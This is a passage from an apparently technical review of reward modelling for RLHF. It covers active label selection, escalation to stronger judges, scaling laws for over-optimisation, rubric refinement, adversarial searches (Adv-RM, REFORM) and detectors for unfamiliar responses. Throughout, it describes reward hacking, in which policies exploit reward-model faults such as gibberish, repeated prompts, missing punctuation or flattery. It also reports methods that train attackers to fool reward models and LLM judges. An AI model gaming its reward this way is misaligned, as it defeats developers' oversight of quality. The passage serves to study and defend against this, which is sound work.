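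The instruction-following results weaken the case for this benefit. Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa as the judge lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six cases with random selection and in three with active selection. The spread between runs suggests that most of these averages reflect one collapsed run out of three. With about 80 runs of each kind, a difference between six collapses and three could easily be chance.

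The trials are also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters and prompts from two public collections. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which is unusual because it picks the pairs with the largest score differences. Most uncertainty methods pick near-ties, where a label usually carries more information.

An argument for labelling pairs with large differences in the policy's implied scores is that one label exposes a big error if those scores strongly favour the wrong response. Lin and colleagues tested a rule of this type with Llama-2. It did well in the first round but ended up worse than random choice. They suggest that large differences are often mistaken early in training but mostly correct later, so the later labels only confirm what the policy has learned.

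*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh and colleagues, and the CoAct paper both trace their rules to a 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues, but they describe its second stage in opposite ways. The CoAct paper describes picking pairs with low confidence, and that version usually beat random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* is therefore good evidence against choosing pairs with large differences when training small models on their own fresh responses, but it doesn't refute uncertainty selection in general.

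### Why selection can fail

Oh and colleagues argue that a selection rule adds little when the policy writes new responses at every step, because even a random pair shows what the policy currently does well or badly. This is plausible but can't fully explain the results across studies. ActiveDPO also selects from new responses and reports gains from selection, while Gleave and Irving found no gain with a fixed pool.

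Another explanation is that the policy has little left to learn. In the CoAct trials, the best and worst methods finished 1.3 points apart on GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B started at 88%, and almost ten points apart on WebInstruct, where it started at 36%.

Poor uncertainty estimates would also make selection little better than chance. Gleave and Irving think this is the main reason their selection by disagreement failed, since their ensembles' disagreement was only weakly related to error. Rules that select near-ties also collect pairs on which people disagree. The CoAct trials largely avoided this because a mathematics problem has a correct answer, and low confidence usually means that the policy can't find it. That may be why low-confidence rules did better there than on summaries.

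Active learning, which selects the examples to label, can fail even when every label is correct. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) tested a wide variety of active learning methods on models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, the methods failed to beat random selection. The paper traces this failure to "collective outliers", groups of examples that the methods tend to select but the models fail to learn. Some were questions about text in an image, and others required outside knowledge. When the researchers removed outliers from the pool, active learning needed significantly fewer labels.

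Such a group could use up a labelling budget. A model that cannot read text in images will remain uncertain about street signs however many labelled signs it is trained on, so the selection rule keeps selecting more of them. A small reward model could get stuck in the same way on pairs of answers about drug interactions, because a label shows which answer is better but doesn't supply the pharmacology the model would need to judge the next pair. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may not help, because the experts agree on the right answer and the reward models may go on disagreeing.

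A developer can guard against this by setting aside some labelled cases from each topic and checking whether accuracy on them rises as labels accumulate. If two hundred labels on drug interactions haven't raised accuracy, two hundred more probably won't either. The topic still belongs in a diagnostic set, because the developer needs to know that the reward model is unreliable there.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

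If a reward model can't learn from a hard comparison, a developer can have another judge decide it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. The reward model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 6,800 comparisons, takes both responses at once and predicts which is better.

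Xu and colleagues' uncertainty score depends on how far a comparison lies from the training data in feature space, so it measures only epistemic uncertainty. They deliberately leave out aleatoric uncertainty because a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but can't settle questions people disagree on. If DeepSeek-R1 rates a comparison as a tie, the system records a 50% preference.

The baseline for this method sent the same number of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 but chose them at random. The tests were RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder set in which a response's style can mislead the reward model about its content.

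| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain cases sent | Accuracy, random cases sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

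DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain comparisons, so counting calls overstates the method's advantage. The method was still faster than random choice at about the same accuracy. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy. Random choice needed 42.5% of the comparisons and 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. With the reward model alone, the policy's win rate was 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. On another test, MT-Bench, one of the random runs scored the same as the best uncertainty-based run.

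These results are more consistent than those for active learning, probably because the task is easier. A training label is useful only if the reward model generalises from it to other comparisons. Xu and colleagues used each DeepSeek-R1 verdict only to replace the reward model's prediction on the same comparison, not to train the reward model, so it didn't have to generalise. A question about drug interactions can therefore be worth sending to DeepSeek-R1 even if a label on it would teach the reward model little, provided that DeepSeek-R1 judges it correctly.

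## Why check the highest-scoring responses, and how are the bad ones found?

Rules that pick uncertain comparisons tend to miss bad responses that the reward model confidently scores high. Training makes these responses more common, because the policy learns to write whatever earns the most reward. Developers therefore have to check the highest-scoring responses, and often have to search for them first, because the policy may almost never write them before training.

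### What happens as the score rises

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they would have to grade new responses at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

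They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(probability now / probability at the start) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10.0 when n is 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

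best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, picking the best of about 150 responses (d = 2) raises the gold score by one point, the maximum, while picking the best of 60,000 (d ≈ 3.2) raises it by only about 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

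Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the real share of each point gained is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, a two-point gain on the proxy brings one point of real improvement, so raising the proxy score would never lower real quality. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise didn't fit this model's assumptions or the proxies had more systematic faults, such as extra reward for praising the user.

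More training data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, worked like stopping early: it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. DPO also over-optimises, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods.

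Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A developer should therefore let K grow with log M, because slower growth wastes some of the labels and faster growth risks over-optimisation. It also means that additional labels soon add little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 25%.

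The theorem behind this formula assumes that the developer picks pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Picking high scorers uses labels more efficiently. For example, with one prompt and error-free labels, finding the best of 100 responses by comparing every pair takes 4,950 labels. A knockout tournament, in which only winners are compared again, can find the best of 4,951 responses with the same number of labels. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,951 is about 3.7 above it.

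### How much weight training gives to high scores

The standard training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β).

With β at 0.2, a response with a reward of 0.9 gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over one with a reward of 0.5. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that a reward model's errors matter most among its highest scores.

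Suppose the rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training with β at 0.2, the top tenth makes up

(e⁵ − e^4.5) / (e⁵ − 1) ≈ 40%

of the policy's responses, and the bottom tenth makes up (e^0.5 − 1) / (e⁵ − 1), or about 0.4%. Before training, each made up 10%.

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* turns this into an exact win rate, the chance that the trained policy's response is truly better than a random response from the starting policy. It assumes that true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that the proxy score depends only on the true reward and has the same uniform distribution, so the proxy's only possible error is to put responses in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, whatever errors the proxy makes, and the win rate is the average true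 reward with each response weighted by exp(proxy score / β).

The table gives the theorem's win rates for a correct proxy and for three faulty ones. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.04 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| Share of responses from the top tenth of scores | 15% | 40% | 86% |
| Win rate, correct proxy | 58% | 81% | 95% |
| Win rate, bottom half in reverse order | 57% | 79% | 95% |
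| Win rate, top half in reverse order | 56% | 63% | 55% |
| Win rate, top and bottom tenths swapped | 50% | 45% | 17% |

Reversing the order of the bottom half of the responses has little effect, and even less as the developer optimises harder, but reversing the top half reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

The size of an error matters as well as its position. A bad response among the top scores does far more damage than a misordering of good ones. If the proxy reverses the order only within the top tenth, the win rate falls by only 0.3 points at β = 0.2 and 2.7 points at β = 0.05, because even the wrong choice is better than 90% of the starting policy's responses. Zhang and colleagues emphasise telling excellent responses from great ones, but by their formula this helps mainly when optimisation is strong (low β).

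The assumption that the proxy score depends only on true quality is unrealistic. Two equally good reviews of a business plan can get different scores because one opens with praise. The exact win rates depend on this assumption, but the exponential weights do not.

### Rubrics that separate the best responses

A developer needs high-scoring responses to correct the top of a reward model's score range, but the starting policy rarely writes any. A stronger model can supply them, but a reward model trained on them may learn that model's style instead of what makes its answers good. Zhang and colleagues tested this on health questions. When the reward model had learned from the starting policy's own responses, policies trained with it won 26.8% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. When it had learned from responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, they won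 22.4%. They note that others have succeeded with such data by using up to 20 million examples, but few specialised subjects have that many.

Their alternative is a rubric, which can only reward what its criteria mention. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 1 to 3, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. GPT-4.1 writes the first rubric from the prompt alone. The loop then has three steps:

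1. Score all the candidate responses to the prompt with the current rubric.
2. Take the two with the highest scores.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and have it rewrite the rubric to reflect the difference.

The loop repeats with the new rubric, which may put two different responses at the top.

One of their examples is a question about a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, who now has chills and double vision. Two responses correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes and called it an emergency. Both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The rewritten rubric also gave two points for saying the girl needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and one for noting that other nerves may be affected. The first response mentioned both and scored 25 out of 27, while the second mentioned neither and scored 22.

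For the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics for general, health and finance prompts. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pairs from 16 leading models. The win rates are the percentage of comparisons won against Qwen3-8B. HealthBench and PRBench are tests that use rubrics written by experts and give scores out of 100.

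| Training | General prompts, wins | LMArena prompts, wins | Health, wins | HealthBench | Finance, wins | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Imitating great responses | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| First rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
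| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

Great pairs beat good pairs in every column, but by only 0.3 points on prompts from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because it added less than one standard error on both sets of general prompts. With 1,000 test prompts and a win rate near 35%, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

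GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both because a different judge's preferences might not have matched the rubric writer's. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. Scores on the two expert tests also rose, which is better evidence of real improvement, though some of the rise on HealthBench could come from longer answers.

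Great pairs mostly improved the rubric's accuracy among high-scoring responses, while good pairs helped more among low-scoring ones, which further supports the explanation. Most kinds of edit came about equally often from both, but good pairs led more often to penalties for obvious mistakes, and great pairs led more often to splitting a broad criterion into parts. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, better and more diverse pairs also reduced over-optimisation.

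The table does not separate the effect of picking the top two responses from the effect of having better responses. Separating them would require a run with random pairs from the same pool and the same number of rewrites. The loop also compares responses that are all fairly good, because strong models wrote them. It can therefore improve the ranking of sensible medical answers, but it is unlikely to find strange text that gets a high score.

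### Training a policy to find bad responses

The exponential weights can make rare, strange text common after training. Suppose all ordinary responses have a reward of 0, and one response in 10,000 contains gibberish and gets a reward of 2 from the reward model. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of gibberish by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so it ends up in 69% of responses. A random sample of 500 responses from the starting policy would have a 95% chance of containing no gibberish.

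Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a second policy to write such responses on purpose. It uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy's own reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that any response scoring below T gets a lower reward than any response scoring above it. So the attacking policy gets the highest reward by writing a response that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores as low as possible.

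The researchers set λ between 8 and 12 because rewarding disagreement alone would favor the wrong cases. Suppose one response scores 4 on R₁ and 2 on R₂, and another scores 0.5 and −1.5. Both gaps are two points, but both models rate the first response well above average, so it is probably good. With λ at 10, the first response gets a reward of −16 and the second gets 15.5.

After training, a filter keeps only responses that score above T on R₁ and whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. If the starting policy's values follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 of its responses would pass the second test.

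Bukharin and colleagues first tried this with a gold model in place of people. The two reward models were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data. The researchers counted an attack as a strict success if R₁ scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded by this measure on 93% of its training prompts and all of the new ones. On the training prompts, the rate fell to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

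An ordinary policy trained against R₁ for three times as long as it took to reach its best gold score produced strict successes on only 3% of training prompts and 1% of new ones. Most of its responses were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. A developer who reads only the top-scoring output of ordinary training can therefore miss serious faults that a directed search finds easily.

They then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model and the judge preferred different responses in a pair. People judged 50 pairs for each method.

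| Reward model | Example of bad text with a high score | Success, judged by people | Success, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Success, judged by Llama 405B | Success of ordinary over-optimisation, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
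| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

In the second row, people found more than three times as many successes as Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same responses can fool a language-model judge, so a developer who uses one to check for faults may undercount them.

Attacks on one of these models mostly failed on the others. They transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Examples that expose faults in one reward model may therefore be of little use for testing another.

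### Adding the bad responses to the training data

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and label the ordinary one as better. The ordinary response must have an above-average score. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged set. They then attack the new model to get the next 1,000 or so pairs. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which they attribute to the pairs being too similar.

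In the experiments with real preference data, policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the experiment with a gold model, the repair raised the policy's best score only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality did not fall afterwards. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would barely notice the repair. The gain was small because RewardBench contains few responses like the ones that caused the trouble.

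The procedure takes 672 hours on one type of Nvidia processor, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Each round takes 192 hours to train the attacking policy and 32 to retrain the reward model. The method uses no human labels. Instead, it assumes that a response is bad if R₁ scores it high and R₂ scores it very low, but sometimes R₂ is wrong. People confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on the three public models, so a developer who used such pairs without checking them might train on some incorrect labels.

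Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between the two reward models tracked true quality. Its correlation with the gold score was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary responses. Among adversarial responses it was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant lower quality. They use the same symbol for the plain spread of the two scores and for R₁ − λR₂, and it is unclear which they plotted. If they plotted R₁ − λR₂, the strong correlation may largely reflect R₂'s ability to detect bad text.

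Labelling the pairs with the most disagreement has had mixed results, and the source of the responses helps explain why. Gleave and Irving chose from existing summaries, where disagreement was only weakly related to error. Adv-RM first creates responses on which the disagreement is extreme. The weak correlation on ordinary responses is also a reason not to subtract a disagreement penalty from the reward throughout training, because the penalty would usually add noise.

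Adv-RM cannot find a fault that both reward models share. If both give extra reward for flattery, a flattering but useless answer scores high on both, and the attacking policy gets no reward for writing it. Shared faults are likely when the models were trained on the same comparisons, because both will have learned any bias in the labels. Adv-RM's high success rates measure how often it finds some kind of fault, so they do not show how many kinds it misses. *Helping or Herding?* found less agreement between reward models that were pre-trained separately, so choosing R₂ from another family should help. People can also read a sample of the responses that both models score highest, since Adv-RM is not rewarded for producing them.

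### Searching with the reward model alone

REFORM, a method from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the policy that wrote a response as evidence of whether the response is good or bad, so it needs no second reward model. To find bad responses with high scores, it trains a policy on preference data with all the labels reversed, so that the policy tends to write harmful answers. At each step, this policy proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the reward model scores the unfinished response with each one added. The search picks a token that scores high, with an adjustment for how likely the token is, and moves on to the next. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM runs the same search with a policy trained on the correct labels, but picks tokens that score low.

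The search starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others suggested that such pairs most influence what the reward model learns. REFORM writes new versions of the responses in these pairs and keeps those that reverse the ranking, such as a new harmful answer that outscores the original harmless one. It then adds them to the training data with the intended label and trains a new reward model from scratch. Continuing to train the old model on the new pairs alone cut its accuracy to about 52%, little better than guessing.

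Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses that another language model had altered by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they had with the earlier reward models, although capitals reduced it slightly more. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both falls could be due to chance. A Gemini model rated policies trained with the new reward models as slightly less harmful.

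REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores than bad responses with high scores. For the high-scoring bad responses, it did no better than simpler methods, such as random changes to the text. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but they became harder to read, so the researchers kept the limit at five. Its poor results on bad responses are a significant weakness for preventing over-optimisation, because training gives most of the weight to high-scoring responses. A good response with a low score does less damage if other good responses to the same prompt score well. The problem is more serious when it affects every good response, for example if the reward model marks down any answer that tells a user the rent exceeds the revenue.

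In principle, REFORM can find faults that all available reward models share, because it never compares one with another. But the policy and the reward model learn from the same preference data, so a mistake in the labels will affect both. The policy's training also doesn't guarantee that a particular response is good. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a user asks what to put in somebody's shampoo as a prank. The original data ranked an answer suggesting glitter or confetti above one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules. REFORM's new "good" response is a refusal containing garbled words, and the reward model scored it far below both. REFORM's label treats this low score as a mistake, but a person might well agree with the score, since the question has harmless answers. Pathmanathan and Huang used automatic labels to save money, and suggest that people could label the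 cases the search finds before a reward model trains on them.

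## Which prompts and responses lie outside what the reward model has learned?

A reward model can misjudge text unlike the text it learned from, even if nobody is searching for its weaknesses. Users may write new kinds of prompts, or the policy may produce new kinds of responses. The developer may also change the standard for a good response, which can't be detected from the text itself.

### New prompts, new responses and new standards

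If a chatbot becomes popular in Manila and many users start writing in a mix of Tagalog and English, the developer needs new labels on those prompts.

Training changes the policy, so its responses shift even if users keep asking the same questions. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that unlimited labels on the old responses would not solve this problem. A reward model can't match people's judgements everywhere, so its training fits it best to the responses that the starting policy wrote often. The direct remedy is to sample new responses from the current policy and have people compare them.

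Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, which is to give each old comparison a weight:

weight = (new probability of winner × new probability of loser) / (old probability of winner × old probability of loser).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5 (3 × 0.5). Retraining the reward model with new weights at intervals during policy training produced policies that beat those from standard training on summarisation and chat tasks, with no new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the newest policy's responses, and reports faster training. But reweighting can only emphasise responses that already exist, so it can't supply the missing comparisons if the policy now opens every answer with praise and none of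 the old responses did.

The weights also depend on people still preferring the same response in each pair. Suppose a developer decides that answers about chest pain must begin by explaining when to call an ambulance. Old comparisons that favour a calm list of possible causes are now wrong, even though the prompts and responses haven't changed. More labels under the old instructions would reinforce the mistake, so the developer has to revise the rubric and relabel the affected comparisons. A detector that uses only the text can't find these comparisons, but the developer could grade a sample of old ones under both versions of the rubric and look for changed verdicts.

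### Scale AI's test with translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They used a small DeBERTa reward model and people's comparisons of English summaries. They translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels. The table gives averages over the three languages.

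| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts reduced it by only 2.0.

To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Calibration was worst when they changed only a few words of the responses, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on ordinary summaries. The results for heavily scrambled text are hard to interpret, because the original labels may no longer apply.

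Even completely random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. This is only partly reassuring, because a summary's quality depends on the post it summarises. A reward model that ranks summaries nearly as well when the post is nonsense may be responding mostly to style.

The detection column comes from a detector called the energy score, which needs only the two rewards:

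energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted pair has higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary pair, so guessing would give 50%. Energy is high when both responses score low. Rewards of −2 and −2.5 give an energy of about 1.5, while rewards of 3 and 2.5 give about −3.5. The detector would therefore tend to miss strange responses with high scores, which are the most important ones to catch before policy training. Bradley-Terry training also does not fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so energy is hard to compare between prompts.

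The study tested only one small reward model on one task, which isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a current reward model would lose. It is more useful as a warning that a reward model may handle unfamiliar prompts but still fail on unfamiliar responses.

### Distance from familiar examples

A developer who can see inside the reward model can use more than its scores. One common detector passes a set of familiar examples through the network, records the internal features f of each, and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance of a new example is then

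d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to the usual variation. A gap of 5 counts as half a unit on a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and as five units on one with a standard deviation of 1. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this distance in a filter that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe. The filter measures how far an input is from the average safe input and from the average unsafe one, and flags it if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

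Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give a way to set the threshold. They train a reward model to discard features irrelevant to people's preferences, then measure how far each response lies from those of the starting policy. If the features follow a normal distribution, the squared distance d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least that far out. They flag responses for which this chance is below 1%. About 1% of ordinary responses would be flagged, so a much larger share during training is a warning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model stood out as outliers, while normal responses from trained policies did not.

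*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a case where distance from the training data was misleading. More conservative DPO training, with a higher β, produced policies whose responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about them. The paper suggests this happened because the responses covered a narrower range. Its detector measured distance from a single average point, which can also mislead. If half the training examples are recipes and half are computer code, a text that mixes the two may lie near the average without resembling either.

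Measuring the distance to the nearest few examples would avoid that problem, but a detector still can't use features that the network doesn't represent. LeVine and colleagues suspect that their reward model represented translated text much as it represented English, because it was pre-trained on many languages. A distance detector might then miss a shift that noticeably lowers the reward model's accuracy.

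### A classifier for old and new data

Another detector is a classifier trained to tell old examples from new ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an example a probability c of being new, then

c / (1 − c)

estimates how many times as common such examples are in the new data. A probability of 0.9 means nine times. For responses, a developer who has both policies can calculate this ratio directly from their probabilities, as Ackermann and colleagues do. No such probabilities exist for users' prompts, so a classifier is more useful there.

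The classifier uses any difference that separates the two sets, even one that has nothing to do with quality. If every new conversation contains this year's date, the classifier can use the date alone and flag all of them. It also needs a fair number of new examples, so it may miss a small group of new users.

### Prediction error on typical responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unfamiliar responses by training a small network to imitate part of the reward model. Their method, caution, has four steps:

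1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal features T for each prompt and response.
2. Train a smaller network to predict these features, using typical responses from the policy.
3. For a new response, measure the squared difference between the predicted features P and the actual features T.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward:

adjusted score = reward − λ‖P − T‖².

The prediction is usually accurate for responses like those in step 2 and poor for unusual ones. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They had Llama-3.2-3B write 512 answers to each test question and selected the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

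| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus error | Lowest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Ignoring the reward model worked best on the two less familiar tests. The choice of features also mattered. Predicting the features of a random network instead of the reward model's gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K. A larger predictor imitated the reward model more closely but selected slightly worse answers, because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

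In one of their examples, the right answer to a laundry problem is 100 pounds. A long response that gave 50 had the highest reward of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the method probably detected the missing answer format. It could also penalize a correct answer in an unusual format. Caution can miss a mistake that the policy makes often, because the predictor learns from the policy's typical responses, right or wrong.

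None of these detectors measures whether a score is wrong. A reward model can generalise correctly to an unfamiliar case, as it mostly did with the translated prompts, and it can be wrong about a familiar one, for example if its training data contain many flattering answers that people liked. A developer can test a detector by labelling a hundred flagged cases and a hundred unflagged ones. If the reward model gets 20 of the flagged cases wrong and 18 of the unflagged ones, the detector is of little use for choosing which cases to label.

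### Relabelling uncertain and influential cases

Some methods combine a sign of unfamiliarity with other information to choose which examples to label. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, UGDA, which selects from the responses that the policy generates during training.

Three reward models, each a low-rank adapter on the same base, score every response. UGDA keeps the half with the highest variance between the three scores. From these it keeps the half with the highest influence, defined as

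influence = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × cos(g, u),

where g is the gradient of the loss on a set of validation examples and u is the update that training on the case would cause. A high value suggests that learning from the case would also help with the validation examples. Sun and colleagues added this filter because they had found that many high-variance cases were of little use.

GPT-4 then grades the remaining quarter of the responses from 1 to 5. UGDA converts each grade to a position in the reward model's range of scores, so that a 1 becomes the 20th percentile and a 5 becomes the top. It then trains the reward models to match these values and retrains the policy with the updated models.

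Sun and colleagues tested UGDA on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a larger reward model as the judge. With reward models based on Gemma-2B, UGDA's policy averaged 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.80 for harmlessness. The best scores among methods that relabelled a random quarter of the responses were 0.69 and 0.61. Using either filter alone gave worse results than using both.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The validation examples came from the test sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the influence filter favoured cases that would help on prompts like those used for testing. The results were also unstable, with the harmlessness score ranging from 0.31 to 0.89 when the researchers varied the two thresholds. On RewardBench, the repaired reward model beat the others in every category except reasoning, perhaps because few reasoning cases passed the filters.

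### Cases where the policy and reward model conflict

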